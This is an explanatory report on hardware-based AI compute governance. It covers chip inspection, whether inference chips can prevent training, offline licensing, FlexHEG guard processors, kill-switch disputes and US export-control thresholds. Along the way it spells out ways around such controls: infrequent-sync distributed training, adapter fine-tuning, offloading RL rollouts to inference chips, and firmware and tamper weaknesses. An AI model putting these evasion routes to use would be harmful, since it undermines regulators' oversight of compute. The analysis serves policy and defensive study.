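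Attestation is also weaker against an operator who can take the chip apart. Shavit assumes that a well-resourced attacker with unlimited physical access could defeat the protections, so inspectors would have to check randomly chosen chips for tampering and read the hashes stored on them. Smaller training runs require more inspections. If an owner had 100,000 chips comparable to the H100, inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would need to make 24,300, or almost a quarter of all the chips.

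## Can a chip be built to run models but not to train them?

A chip with one model's weights fixed in its circuits can't retrain that model, but any chip that can load new models can in principle also train them, though doing so may be slow or expensive. Slowing the links between groups of chips is a more promising limit, because it obstructs very large training runs and hardly affects people who use finished models. This limit separates training from use less well for reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model.

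A government may want to limit training without switching off AI services that people already use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set number of operations, and notes that regulatory proposals often mention 10²⁵ as a first ceiling. If a hospital's chips could only run models, they could stay on during such a pause. Exporters could also sell such chips more freely, and inspectors looking for hidden training would have fewer chips to check.

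### How training differs from inference

Inference calculates each layer's outputs from its table of weights, W, and its inputs, x, which takes about 2 operations per weight for every token. Training does the same calculation and then works backwards. If e lists how strongly each output of the layer affects the model's error, the chip calculates:

- the layer's outputs, Wx
- the values to pass back to the previous layer, Wᵀe
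- an adjustment for every weight, exᵀ

Wᵀ is the same table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. Each line takes about 2 operations per weight, so training takes about 6 per weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights, training takes about 48 billion operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for inference.

All three lines are matrix multiplications when the chip processes many tokens together. A matrix unit that can do the first can generally do the other two, so a designer can't prevent training by leaving out the arithmetic it needs.

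Training and running a model differ more in how much the chip has to store. In a common arrangement for training, shown in the table, the chip calculates with 16-bit numbers but keeps a more exact copy of each weight. Adam, the usual training method, also keeps two running averages per weight to set the size of the next adjustment.

| Stored for each weight | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
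| 16-bit adjustment (gradient) | 2 bytes | none |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | none |
| Two 32-bit running averages | 8 bytes | none |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total for 8 billion weights | 128 GB | 16 GB |

Training also has to store activations for the backward pass, and inference has to store the key-value cache.

### Limits on number formats and memory

Google's first TPU was built only for inference. Its 8-bit integers were a poor fit for training, which makes many tiny adjustments to a model's weights. If the 256 possible values of an 8-bit integer are spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. A training step that should raise a weight by 0.0001 would then have no effect, because rounding would return the weight to its old value. A thousand such steps should raise the weight by 0.1 but would leave it unchanged.

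Google designed its next TPU for training, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The first chip's number format made training inconvenient, but a determined owner could probably still have trained a small network on it very slowly. Jouppi and colleagues report that the chip could also multiply 16-bit integers at a quarter of its full speed, and the host server could have kept exact copies of the weights.

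Training itself has since moved towards shorter numbers. Google's TPU 8t, its 2026 chip for large training runs, has circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers, which Gupta and Mugazambi say double the speed of its matrix unit. Some parts of training still need more bits, so the chip mixes formats. *Jet-RL* (2026) proposes 8-bit floating-point numbers for both training and generation in reinforcement learning. A chip limited to 4-bit numbers would still be awkward to train on, but it would also be poorly suited to running models that need more bits for some layers.

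A memory limit is a poor way to allow running models but prevent training them, because large models need so much memory just to run. On the figures above, a system that can hold a model at 16 bits per weight can train one an eighth of the size. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB for its weights at that precision, and a system with that much memory could train a model with about 50 billion weights.

Owners can also train with less memory by leaving the 8-billion-weight model unchanged and training only a low-rank adapter. An adapter with 1% as many weights has 80 million, which need about 1.3 GB at 16 bytes each. Adding the model's own 16 GB of weights brings the total to about 17 GB before activations, far less than the 128 GB for full training and hardly more than inference needs.

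Full training would be much less practical on a chip that relies on its own SRAM. The first Groq chip holds 0.23 GB, so holding the 128 GB needed for training would take about 560 chips, compared with 70 to hold the weights for inference. That would discourage most buyers, but somebody who already owned thousands of these chips for a large service would have enough.

### Links between chips

In a large training run, groups of chips have to combine their adjustments at every step, while separate copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest post in the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs are really collections of disconnected chips in different places. He considers them poorly suited to training the largest models but still useful for running models.

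Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed turning this difference into a hardware rule in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). In their "fixed set" design, a chip has fast connections to a small group of chips chosen in advance and slow connections to everything else. Buyers could run a large model on one group, but they couldn't easily join hundreds of groups into a training cluster.

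A rough calculation shows how slow the outside connection would have to be. Suppose each group of eight H100s processes 128,000 tokens per step while training an 8-billion-weight model. At 40% of peak speed, the calculation for each step takes about 1.9 seconds. The adjustments come to 16 GB, and each group has to send roughly twice that, once to add up the adjustments and once to share the result.

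| Connection out of each group | Time for one exchange | Slowdown if groups exchange every step | Slowdown if they exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.6 seconds | 2.3 times | hardly any |
| 10 gigabits a second | 26 seconds | 14 times | hardly any |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.3 minutes | 130 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 megabits a second | 7 hours | 13,000 times | 27 times |

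The last column represents the main way around a fixed set, which is for groups of chips to train separately and combine their results only occasionally. This probably makes each training step somewhat less useful. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing power. A limit of 1 gigabit a second would therefore look strong against today's ordinary training software but be weak against software written to get around it.

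The limit could be much lower if the chips only served text. Eight H100s that each produce 4,800 tokens a second generate only about 1.2 megabits of text a second, so even the slowest connection in the table would be enough. That connection would be inconvenient for services that handle video. Loading a new 16 GB model over it would take three and a half hours, but an operator who changes models once a month could accept that delay.

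A fixed set also can't prevent training inside the group. At the same 40% of peak speed, eight H100s would take about 100 years to do 10²⁵ operations, 72 would take 11 years and 1,024 would take nine months. But eight chips could train the 8-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens in only about 25 minutes. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests would probably take far less data. So a small enough fixed set can make large training runs impractically slow but not small ones, and to keep doing this, the set has to get smaller as chips get faster.

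Some of the necessary parts already exist. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that the H100 has counters for the traffic on its links, and that designers could add a maximum value to them. But those counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. A reliable limit would need protection from tampering, which a guard processor might provide.

### Weights that can't be changed

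A hardwired model chip separates running a model from training it most firmly. Its owner can calculate how to improve the weights, on this chip or another, but can't make those changes to the circuits.

Some training may be possible even on Taalas's HC1, which lets its owner load adapters. The owner can improve an adapter without a backward pass by making a small random change to it, running the model on some test questions, and keeping the change if the answers improve. This requires only inference. It is very inefficient, because each trial tests only one random change, while a backward pass computes an adjustment for every trainable weight using about as much compute as two forward passes. But an adapter is small, so the method could work for a narrow task.

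A less extreme design could store weights in a memory that wears out, as flash memory does. If the memory survived 10,000 rewrites, its owner could load a new model every day for 27 years, but a training run with a million steps would wear it out within the first 1%. Owners could make fewer, larger updates, though, so this limit would work better against long training runs than against fine-tuning.

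Most buyers want to load new models often without wearing out the chip. When ordinary memory holds the weights, the owner can load retrained weights as easily as another company's model.

### Chips that companies sell for inference

Google has roughly alternated between TPUs designed for inference and TPUs designed for training. In 2026 it announced both at once. The specifications come from Gupta and Mugazambi, except the link speed, which is from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

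| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Large-scale pre-training | Serving, reasoning and generating samples |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Links between chips | 19.2 terabits/s | 19.2 terabits/s |
| Largest directly linked group | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |

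The 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak arithmetic rate, links of the same speed and more memory. None of these specifications would stop it from training models, and Google Cloud recommends it for reinforcement learning as well as inference. A third system, the 8tx, is for confidential inference, but Google Cloud also describes it as suitable for small-scale training.

The largest difference is the size of the group, but the 8i's is still large, with 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 can be active at a time. If the 8i does 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit rate and training achieves 40% of that rate, one full group could do 10²⁵ operations in about eight weeks. A rule that exempted chips sold for inference would therefore exempt a machine capable of a very large training run.

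In *AReaL-Hex* (2025), Yan, Jiang and colleagues compared two NVIDIA GPUs, the H800 and the inference-oriented H20, which has plenty of memory bandwidth but does arithmetic much more slowly. At rental prices, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating text, and the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 at training. Even so, 88 H20s could run a whole reinforcement learning job, including the training steps. Training costs about three times as much on H20s, which matters to a company choosing between the two chips but wouldn't stop a buyer who could get only the H20.

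Missing software may be a bigger obstacle for now. Groq designed its chips and compiler for inference, and Golden and colleagues struggled to get even variants of Llama to run on them. An outside team that wanted to train on such a system would first have to write much of the software. That could take years, but once somebody had published the software, every owner could use it.

### Generating answers during reinforcement learning

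Reinforcement learning makes the separation harder still, because it includes a great deal of inference. In the version used to teach models mathematics or programming, each round works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many problems.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The chips that generate answers load the new weights, and the next round begins.

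The first step runs on the same software that companies use to serve models to customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real requests to measure how much of each round this step takes. *History Rhymes* (2025), *SortedRL* (2026) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) give figures for other models and answer lengths.

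| Source | What the model was doing | Share spent generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics or code, answer limit set at 32,000 tokens or higher | over 95% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Real requests, long reasoning | 58% |
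| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | A model with 1.5 billion weights | at least 50% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Real requests, shorter answers | 49% |

The highest figures may not be typical, since *History Rhymes* presents a method for speeding up generation, and such a method helps most with long answers. They are also mostly shares of time, and generation makes up a much smaller share of the operations. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations if the model trains on every token it generates.

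The shares of time are higher because generation uses the hardware so badly. Somala estimates that GPUs reach about 10% of their peak rate when they generate tokens and 30 to 50% when they train. With 40% for training, the relative times are

generation: 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20

training: 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15

which makes generation 57% of the total, close to what Gholipour and colleagues measured. Waiting raises it further. In one case from *History Rhymes*, the GPU that finished first then stood idle for about 76% of the generation phase, until the longest answer was complete.

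Inference chips can take over generation. If generation takes a share g of the time and moves to other chips, the original chips can do up to 1 ÷ (1 − g) times as many training steps, which is about twice as many for a share of 49% and about 11 times as many for 91%. Yan and colleagues tested this division on real hardware, with H20s generating answers and H800s training. For about the same rental cost, the mixture finished at least 1.49 times as fast as either type of GPU alone. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that spreads reinforcement learning over mid-range and older GPUs, so the generating chips don't have to be new.

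A government that limited sales of training chips but not inference chips would therefore still add to buyers' training capacity. The limit would still matter for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text, because that stage does not involve generating answers. It would matter much less for a buyer who downloaded a published model and improved it with reinforcement learning, which does.

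A fixed set would not stop generation either, because the answers are only text and the groups don't need to exchange adjustments. The weak point is the fourth step, when every generating group needs the new weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, this means sending each group 16 GB per round, which takes about two minutes at 1 gigabit a second and three and a half hours at 10 megabits a second. The groups can keep generating with slightly outdated weights in the meantime, but not indefinitely, because the answers become less useful for training. Developers could shorten the transfer by training only an adapter. If the adapter were 1% of the model's size, sending it would take about two minutes even on the slower connection.

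Frequent changes of weights might also reveal reinforcement learning, which depends on loading slightly different weights every few minutes. A company that serves customers has little reason to do this. An inspector who could see only power readings might conclude that the generating chips were doing ordinary inference, but a log of when the weights changed would show the frequent updates.

### Harm from finished models

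Even a perfect inference-only chip would let its owner misuse any model it can run. Several of the dangers that Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent, such as mass disinformation and cyberattacks, come from using a model after training. More chips allow more misuse. For example, a thousand H100s, each running an 8-billion-weight model at 4,800 tokens a second, could together write 4.8 million tokens of fraudulent messages every second.

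Inference can also speed up the development of other models. IFP, a US think tank, points out that companies use inference chips to generate artificial training data, which they can send to a training cluster anywhere. Somala adds a second way, automated research. If AI systems can design new models and improve training methods, somebody with many inference chips can run more of these systems at once. Whoever runs them would still need training hardware to test the ideas, but better methods could let them do more with the hardware they had.

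## Can a guard inside the hardware limit what a programmable chip computes?

A guard built into a chip can limit how long the chip runs, how much it computes or whose software it loads. It can't reliably distinguish a harmful computation from a harmless one, because the two can consist of the same operations. The simplest guard stops a chip that has no current permit, and may need only new firmware. Guards that check the computation itself are mostly still proposals. Either kind would let somebody control hardware that other people have bought.

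### The argument from generality

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk whose first example is copyright disputes, Doctorow (2011) argued that lawmakers misjudge computers because they treat programs as features. A government can ban hands-free phones from cars and the cars will still be cars, but nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one. According to Doctorow, a supposedly limited "appliance" is usually a full computer with extra software that stops its owner from running certain programs.

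A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 supports part of this argument. It says that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever take some forbidden action.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P in isolation and takes the forbidden action once P has finished.
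3. The new program takes the forbidden action only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but an imperfect one can still be useful. A cautious checker can reject every program it cannot show to be harmless, though it will also reject some harmless ones. A guard can also watch a program run instead of predicting what it will do. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say it is unclear how much these theoretical limits matter for AI chips, because a guard could log the operations a chip carries out.

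Some rules don't depend on a program's behaviour. A chip can stop after a set number of operations, whatever they were for. It can also refuse to run software without an approved signature, as iPhones do. Somebody has to judge the program before signing it, but the chip only has to check the signature.

### Identical operations, different weights

Signed software and operation counts say little about what an AI model will do. Take one output with two inputs, 3 and 1, and suppose that the model answers a request if the output is positive and refuses if it is negative:

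model A: 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5

model B: (−2) × 3 + 1 × 1 = −5

Model A answers and model B refuses, but the chip does two multiplications and one addition for each, in the same order. Real models have billions of weights, and a single weight rarely has such a clear effect. But two models with the same layers still need the same matrix multiplications, even if only one of them helps with cyberattacks. A guard that checks only the instructions can't tell them apart, whether the chip is a GPU, a TPU or a Groq chip.

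A guard that can read the weights could compare their hash with a list of forbidden or approved models. Changing one weight slightly gives a different hash, so a list of forbidden models would be easy to evade. A list of approved models would be much harder to evade, but every owner who fine-tuned a model would need approval for the result.

Even an approved model can do harm. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The hardware cannot detect whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

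### Offline licensing

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, avoids these problems by controlling only whether a chip runs. His design for "offline licensing", an idea from earlier researchers, works as follows:

1. The owner asks a regulator for a licence for a particular chip.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that set the pace of a chip's work.
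3. The chip checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, about a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request a licence by email and load the file by hand.

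The scheme could make stolen and smuggled chips useless within weeks. It would also let a regulator stop chips in an emergency by withholding new licences, though owners might have saved some up. It would not limit what a licensed owner computes.

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a robust version of such a guard would take about six months to develop and that existing chips could have it within a year. He concluded from NVIDIA's documentation that the H100 probably has the necessary security features. The chip checks that its firmware is genuine, rejects older versions, and has some memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite.

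That memory could be a serious constraint. Petrie suggests recording used licences in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds may be free. If each licence uses up one fuse and the chip has to last five years, the average licence must be at least this long:

| Free fuses | Average length of a licence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 91 days |
| 50 | 37 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
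| 200 | 9 days |

Longer licences let a smuggled chip keep working for longer. Restarts increase the number of licences a chip needs, because in this design it loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off. A chip that restarted once a week would need 260 licences in five years. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh permission each time it starts. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but it could not restart while the regulator was unreachable.

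A gentler version slows the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A one-month training run would then take more than eight years, but the owner could still use the chip for small jobs.

Firmware alone offers little protection against someone who can physically alter the chip. Another design by Petrie, which Ansari also describes, spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip so that an attacker would have to defeat them one by one. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attacks that extract secrets from a circuit's power use.

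### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, NVIDIA limited how fast some of its consumer graphics cards, which are programmable chips, could mine cryptocurrency, so that more of the cards would go to gamers. Users eventually found ways around the limit.

The mining limiter was close to what Doctorow had called impossible, a computer that runs every program but one. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, because a licensed chip doesn't have to recognise what kind of work it is doing. The limiter is therefore a stronger warning about guards that classify workloads than about guards that only count clock cycles. It is still a discouraging precedent for both, because its opponents were people trying to make money from graphics cards, while a guard on AI chips might have to withstand a government.

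### A second processor that checks the first

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would check the work itself. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor. It could check a training run like this:

1. The developer's software declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the data it uses.
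2. The guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the results and compares them with the AI chip's answers.
3. It adds the declared operations to a record of the whole job and compares this record with a rule, such as a limit on total training operations.
4. If the job complies, the processor signs a statement that reveals nothing else about the model. If it doesn't comply, the processor can block the job, provided that it has been set up to enforce rules.
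5. If sensors detect that somebody is opening the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip.

The guarantee processor can be much slower than the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to keep up with one of the 192 processor blocks in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. A guarantee processor that rechecks one operation in 192 at random has about a 93% chance of catching at least one of 500 false results.

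Adding up operations across many chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back. The total is 3,000, but if A added B's total to its own, it would get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each guard keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. With a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

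A developer could also try to split a large run into smaller ones by saving the weights at the limit and loading them into a new run. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's approval or a waiting period before outside data could be loaded. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

The position of the guard determines how much it sees and how fast it has to be. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work needed to encrypt data at three points on an H100, as a share of the chip's own peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic:

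| Data passing through the guard | Speed | Encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Direct links between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Traffic to and from HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

A guard on the network connection is the easiest to add to existing servers, because it can replace the network card and doesn't depend on the AI chip's inner workings. Like a network tap, it would show how chips work together on a large training run but little of what happens inside one server.

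FlexHEG could enforce a wider range of rules than offline licensing. Petrie and colleagues list limits on training compute, location and the number of chips in a cluster. A developer could also encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices with its misuse filters in place. This avoids part of the problem of identical operations, because the hardware only has to make sure that the approved filter runs alongside the approved model, without recognising misuse itself.

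Much of this doesn't exist yet. By April 2025 there was a prototype that monitored power use, but the full design needs far more:

- The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably break the best enclosures made today.
- The guards need software that can check complex claims about a large cluster. With 100,000 chips, the log of operations would grow by about a gigabyte a second, too fast for every guard to keep a full copy.
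- A rule that stops training when a model becomes too capable needs tests that developers can't train the model to fail on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. However, they estimate that chips with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace other chips in frontier development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, these chips would not have displaced the others before the end of 2028, so the 2027 date depended on adding guards to existing hardware.

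### How ready are the proposals?

Ansari's taxonomy includes these two ideas among its 20 mechanisms. He reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026, merged those that overlapped, and sorted the resulting mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. He then rated each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a standard measure of how close an invention is to practical use. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

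| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, workload classification with a cooperative operator | Physical inspection | Export controls, refusal of service by cloud companies, reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registry, location checks by software | Attestation with existing commercial features | Limits on cluster networks, controls on chipmaking supplies |
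| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of training, FlexHEG, attestation that resists states | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' approval | Network limits built into the chip |

Several mechanisms have more than one rating, so the table shows the main ones. "Requires R&D" means that an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Hardware-enforced licences still had this rating in April 2026, two years after Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready within a year. His estimate may have been too optimistic, or no manufacturer may have wanted to build that version.

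The ratings are based on Ansari's reading of other people's papers, not on hardware tests. They help separate what governments can do now from what they would have to pay to develop. They are less useful for judging whether a mechanism would survive an attack, so Ansari treats that separately. He expects current security features to stop most companies that want to avoid rules, but not a state with a specialised laboratory, which could alter individual chips, though hardly thousands of them. He considers a hidden flaw inserted at the factory more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run.

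### Would a narrower chip be easier to guard?

No one seems to have built guards for both a general-purpose chip and a specialised one and compared them, so the answer has to come mostly from reasoning about the designs.

A guard has less to check on a specialised chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guard a library of approved operations. They expect the library to be fairly small because AI chips are already specialised, noting that Google's TPUs mainly support tensor operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few other functions. A chip that could also run a web server and a database would need a far larger library.

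A fixed schedule should help even more. Rice's theorem applies to programs whose branches and loops can depend on their data. A program compiled for a Groq chip has no branches, so before it runs, a guard could count its operations and calculate exactly when it will end. The guard could then compare the chip's activity with the schedule and treat any difference as a fault or an attack. On a GPU, a program's path may depend on its data, as in a mixture-of-experts model, so the developer can't always declare every step in advance.

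Developers can get some of the same benefit on a GPU by giving up some of its flexibility. Petrie and Aarne describe a software framework that would be the only way to use the chip and would offer only operations that a guard can check. The hardware would still be programmable, but users could do less with it.

On the other hand, every new chip design needs a guard that fits it. Petrie and Aarne expect built-in guards to take years for each type of chip, and auditors would have to examine each guard. The cost of this work is largely fixed, so it matters most for chips that sell in small numbers. If designing and auditing a guard cost $20 million, it would add $20 to the price of each chip in a run of a million but $1,000 in a run of 20,000.

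The layout of a specialised system can also make a guard harder to build. A sealed enclosure with many chips has to keep working when one of them fails. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. On a Cerebras wafer, most data never leaves the silicon, so a guard that inspects this data would have to be part of the wafer.

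A separate guard on the network connection would avoid much of the redesign because it could work with many kinds of chip. But it could inspect only the data that crosses the connection, so it would lose much of the advantage of a simple instruction set. A narrow chip with a built-in guard is therefore probably the easiest to check, though a fleet with many different kinds of narrow chip could be harder to guard than a fleet of identical GPUs.

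### The dispute over kill switches

Ansari notes that a guard that can disable chips remotely would give the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone who imports them. A government could use it to shut down the chips in a rival's hospitals and banks as easily as to stop a dangerous training run.

The guard could also create new security flaws. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) argued that if a computer can run software its owner can't see or stop, anyone who hijacks that ability can run hidden software too. He added that this gives governments a reason to ban people from publishing flaws in the controls. In Petrie's licensing scheme, anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could issue unlimited licences. If chips can be disabled remotely, an attacker might be able to shut down thousands in data centres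 at once.

NVIDIA made similar objections in August 2025, shortly after Chinese officials had questioned it about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. It said publicly that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. It argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and owners could not control, and that it would damage trust in American technology. It did not object to optional software that owners control, such as a feature for finding or wiping a lost phone. NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers may prefer a supplier whose chips Washington cannot turn off, but its security argument may still be right.

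Petrie and colleagues, who support guards, reply that they would publish the whole design so that anyone could look for backdoors. They would also keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could destroy a chip remotely, and they suggest requiring several states to sign any change to the rules.

Shared control works better for changing rules than for renewing permits. Suppose five states hold keys and any change needs four signatures. No state can impose a rule alone, but any two can block a change by refusing to sign. If the chips also need a permit that is renewed regularly with four signatures, any two states could stop all of those chips by doing nothing. Lowering the permit requirement to two signatures would prevent this, but then any two states could keep a chip running against the wishes of the other three.

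A guard that only verifies claims avoids this danger because it cannot stop anything. The owner could use it to prove that a training run stayed below a limit, and other states would decide how to respond if the owner refused. Doctorow similarly opposes security chips that restrict what owners can run, but supports ones that reliably show owners which software is running and let them decide which to trust. Such a chip protects its owner from hidden programs. For oversight, outsiders would also have to trust its reports, and a determined owner could still break the rules openly.

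Doctorow's objection that attackers always break such locks is weaker for AI chips than for films or music. Once one person has removed the lock from a film, everyone can copy it. Someone who physically alters a chip unlocks only that chip, and a large training run needs thousands. But if the firmware has a flaw, one person can publish a method that works on every chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that firmware locks will be imperfect and recommends them to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

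US legislation has focused on a more modest measure. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates this method as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method could reveal that a chip had left the country where its buyer was supposed to use it, but it would not record what the chip computes or let anyone turn the chip off.

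## Can chip export rules keep up with specialised designs?

US export rules rate an AI chip mainly by how much arithmetic it can do each second. This works well for chips that train large models but less well for specialised chips, because some of them get their speed from memory or built-in weights and can run a trained model quickly despite a low rating. Meanwhile, some server CPUs have exceeded the limits. The government has closed several gaps, but usually after companies had spent months selling chips that the gaps allowed.

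### Why hardware attracts regulation

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can regulate AI through its hardware:

- Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.
- An inspector can count chips and measure their speed.
- A government can keep chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm.
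- Few companies can make advanced chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips.

Specialisation makes it harder to measure computing power by counting chips. A thousand H100s is a meaningful quantity of computing power, but "a thousand AI chips" could mean a thousand Cerebras wafers or a thousand chips that each run one small model, so the rules need a common unit. Sastry and colleagues also recommend that governments regularly review which hardware the rules cover.

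### How the rules rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its unit is total processing performance (TPP). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of the controls, quotes the official definition, which amounts to

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because each multiplication and addition counts as a separate operation. Data sheets usually count them this way already, so their figure for operations per second only needs multiplying by the bit length. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating just because it uses shorter numbers. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 15,840 either way. If different number formats give different results, the highest counts. Exporters must use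 the theoretical peak for ordinary matrices, without the doubling that NVIDIA advertises for matrices in which half of the weights are zero.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area counts only if the factory used the three-dimensional transistors found in processes of about 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, this measure helps separate newer, more efficient chips from older ones. It also makes the limit harder to avoid by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

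The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced performance density and set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower |

Exports to China in the upper category need a full licence, while those in the lower category may qualify for a faster procedure. BIS issued another large rule in November 2026, but a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds.

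The ratings below are calculations from published specifications:

| Chip | Operations per second | TPP | Area | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 990 trillion, 16-bit | 15,840 | 814 mm² | 19.5 | Upper |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 trillion, 16-bit | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | None |
| First Groq chip | Over 725 trillion, 8-bit | Over 5,800 | 725 mm² | Over 8 | Upper |
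| Taalas HC1, counted as 4-bit | 272 trillion | 1,090 | 815 mm² | 1.3 | None |
| Taalas HC1, counted as 8-bit | 272 trillion | 2,180 | 815 mm² | 2.7 | None |

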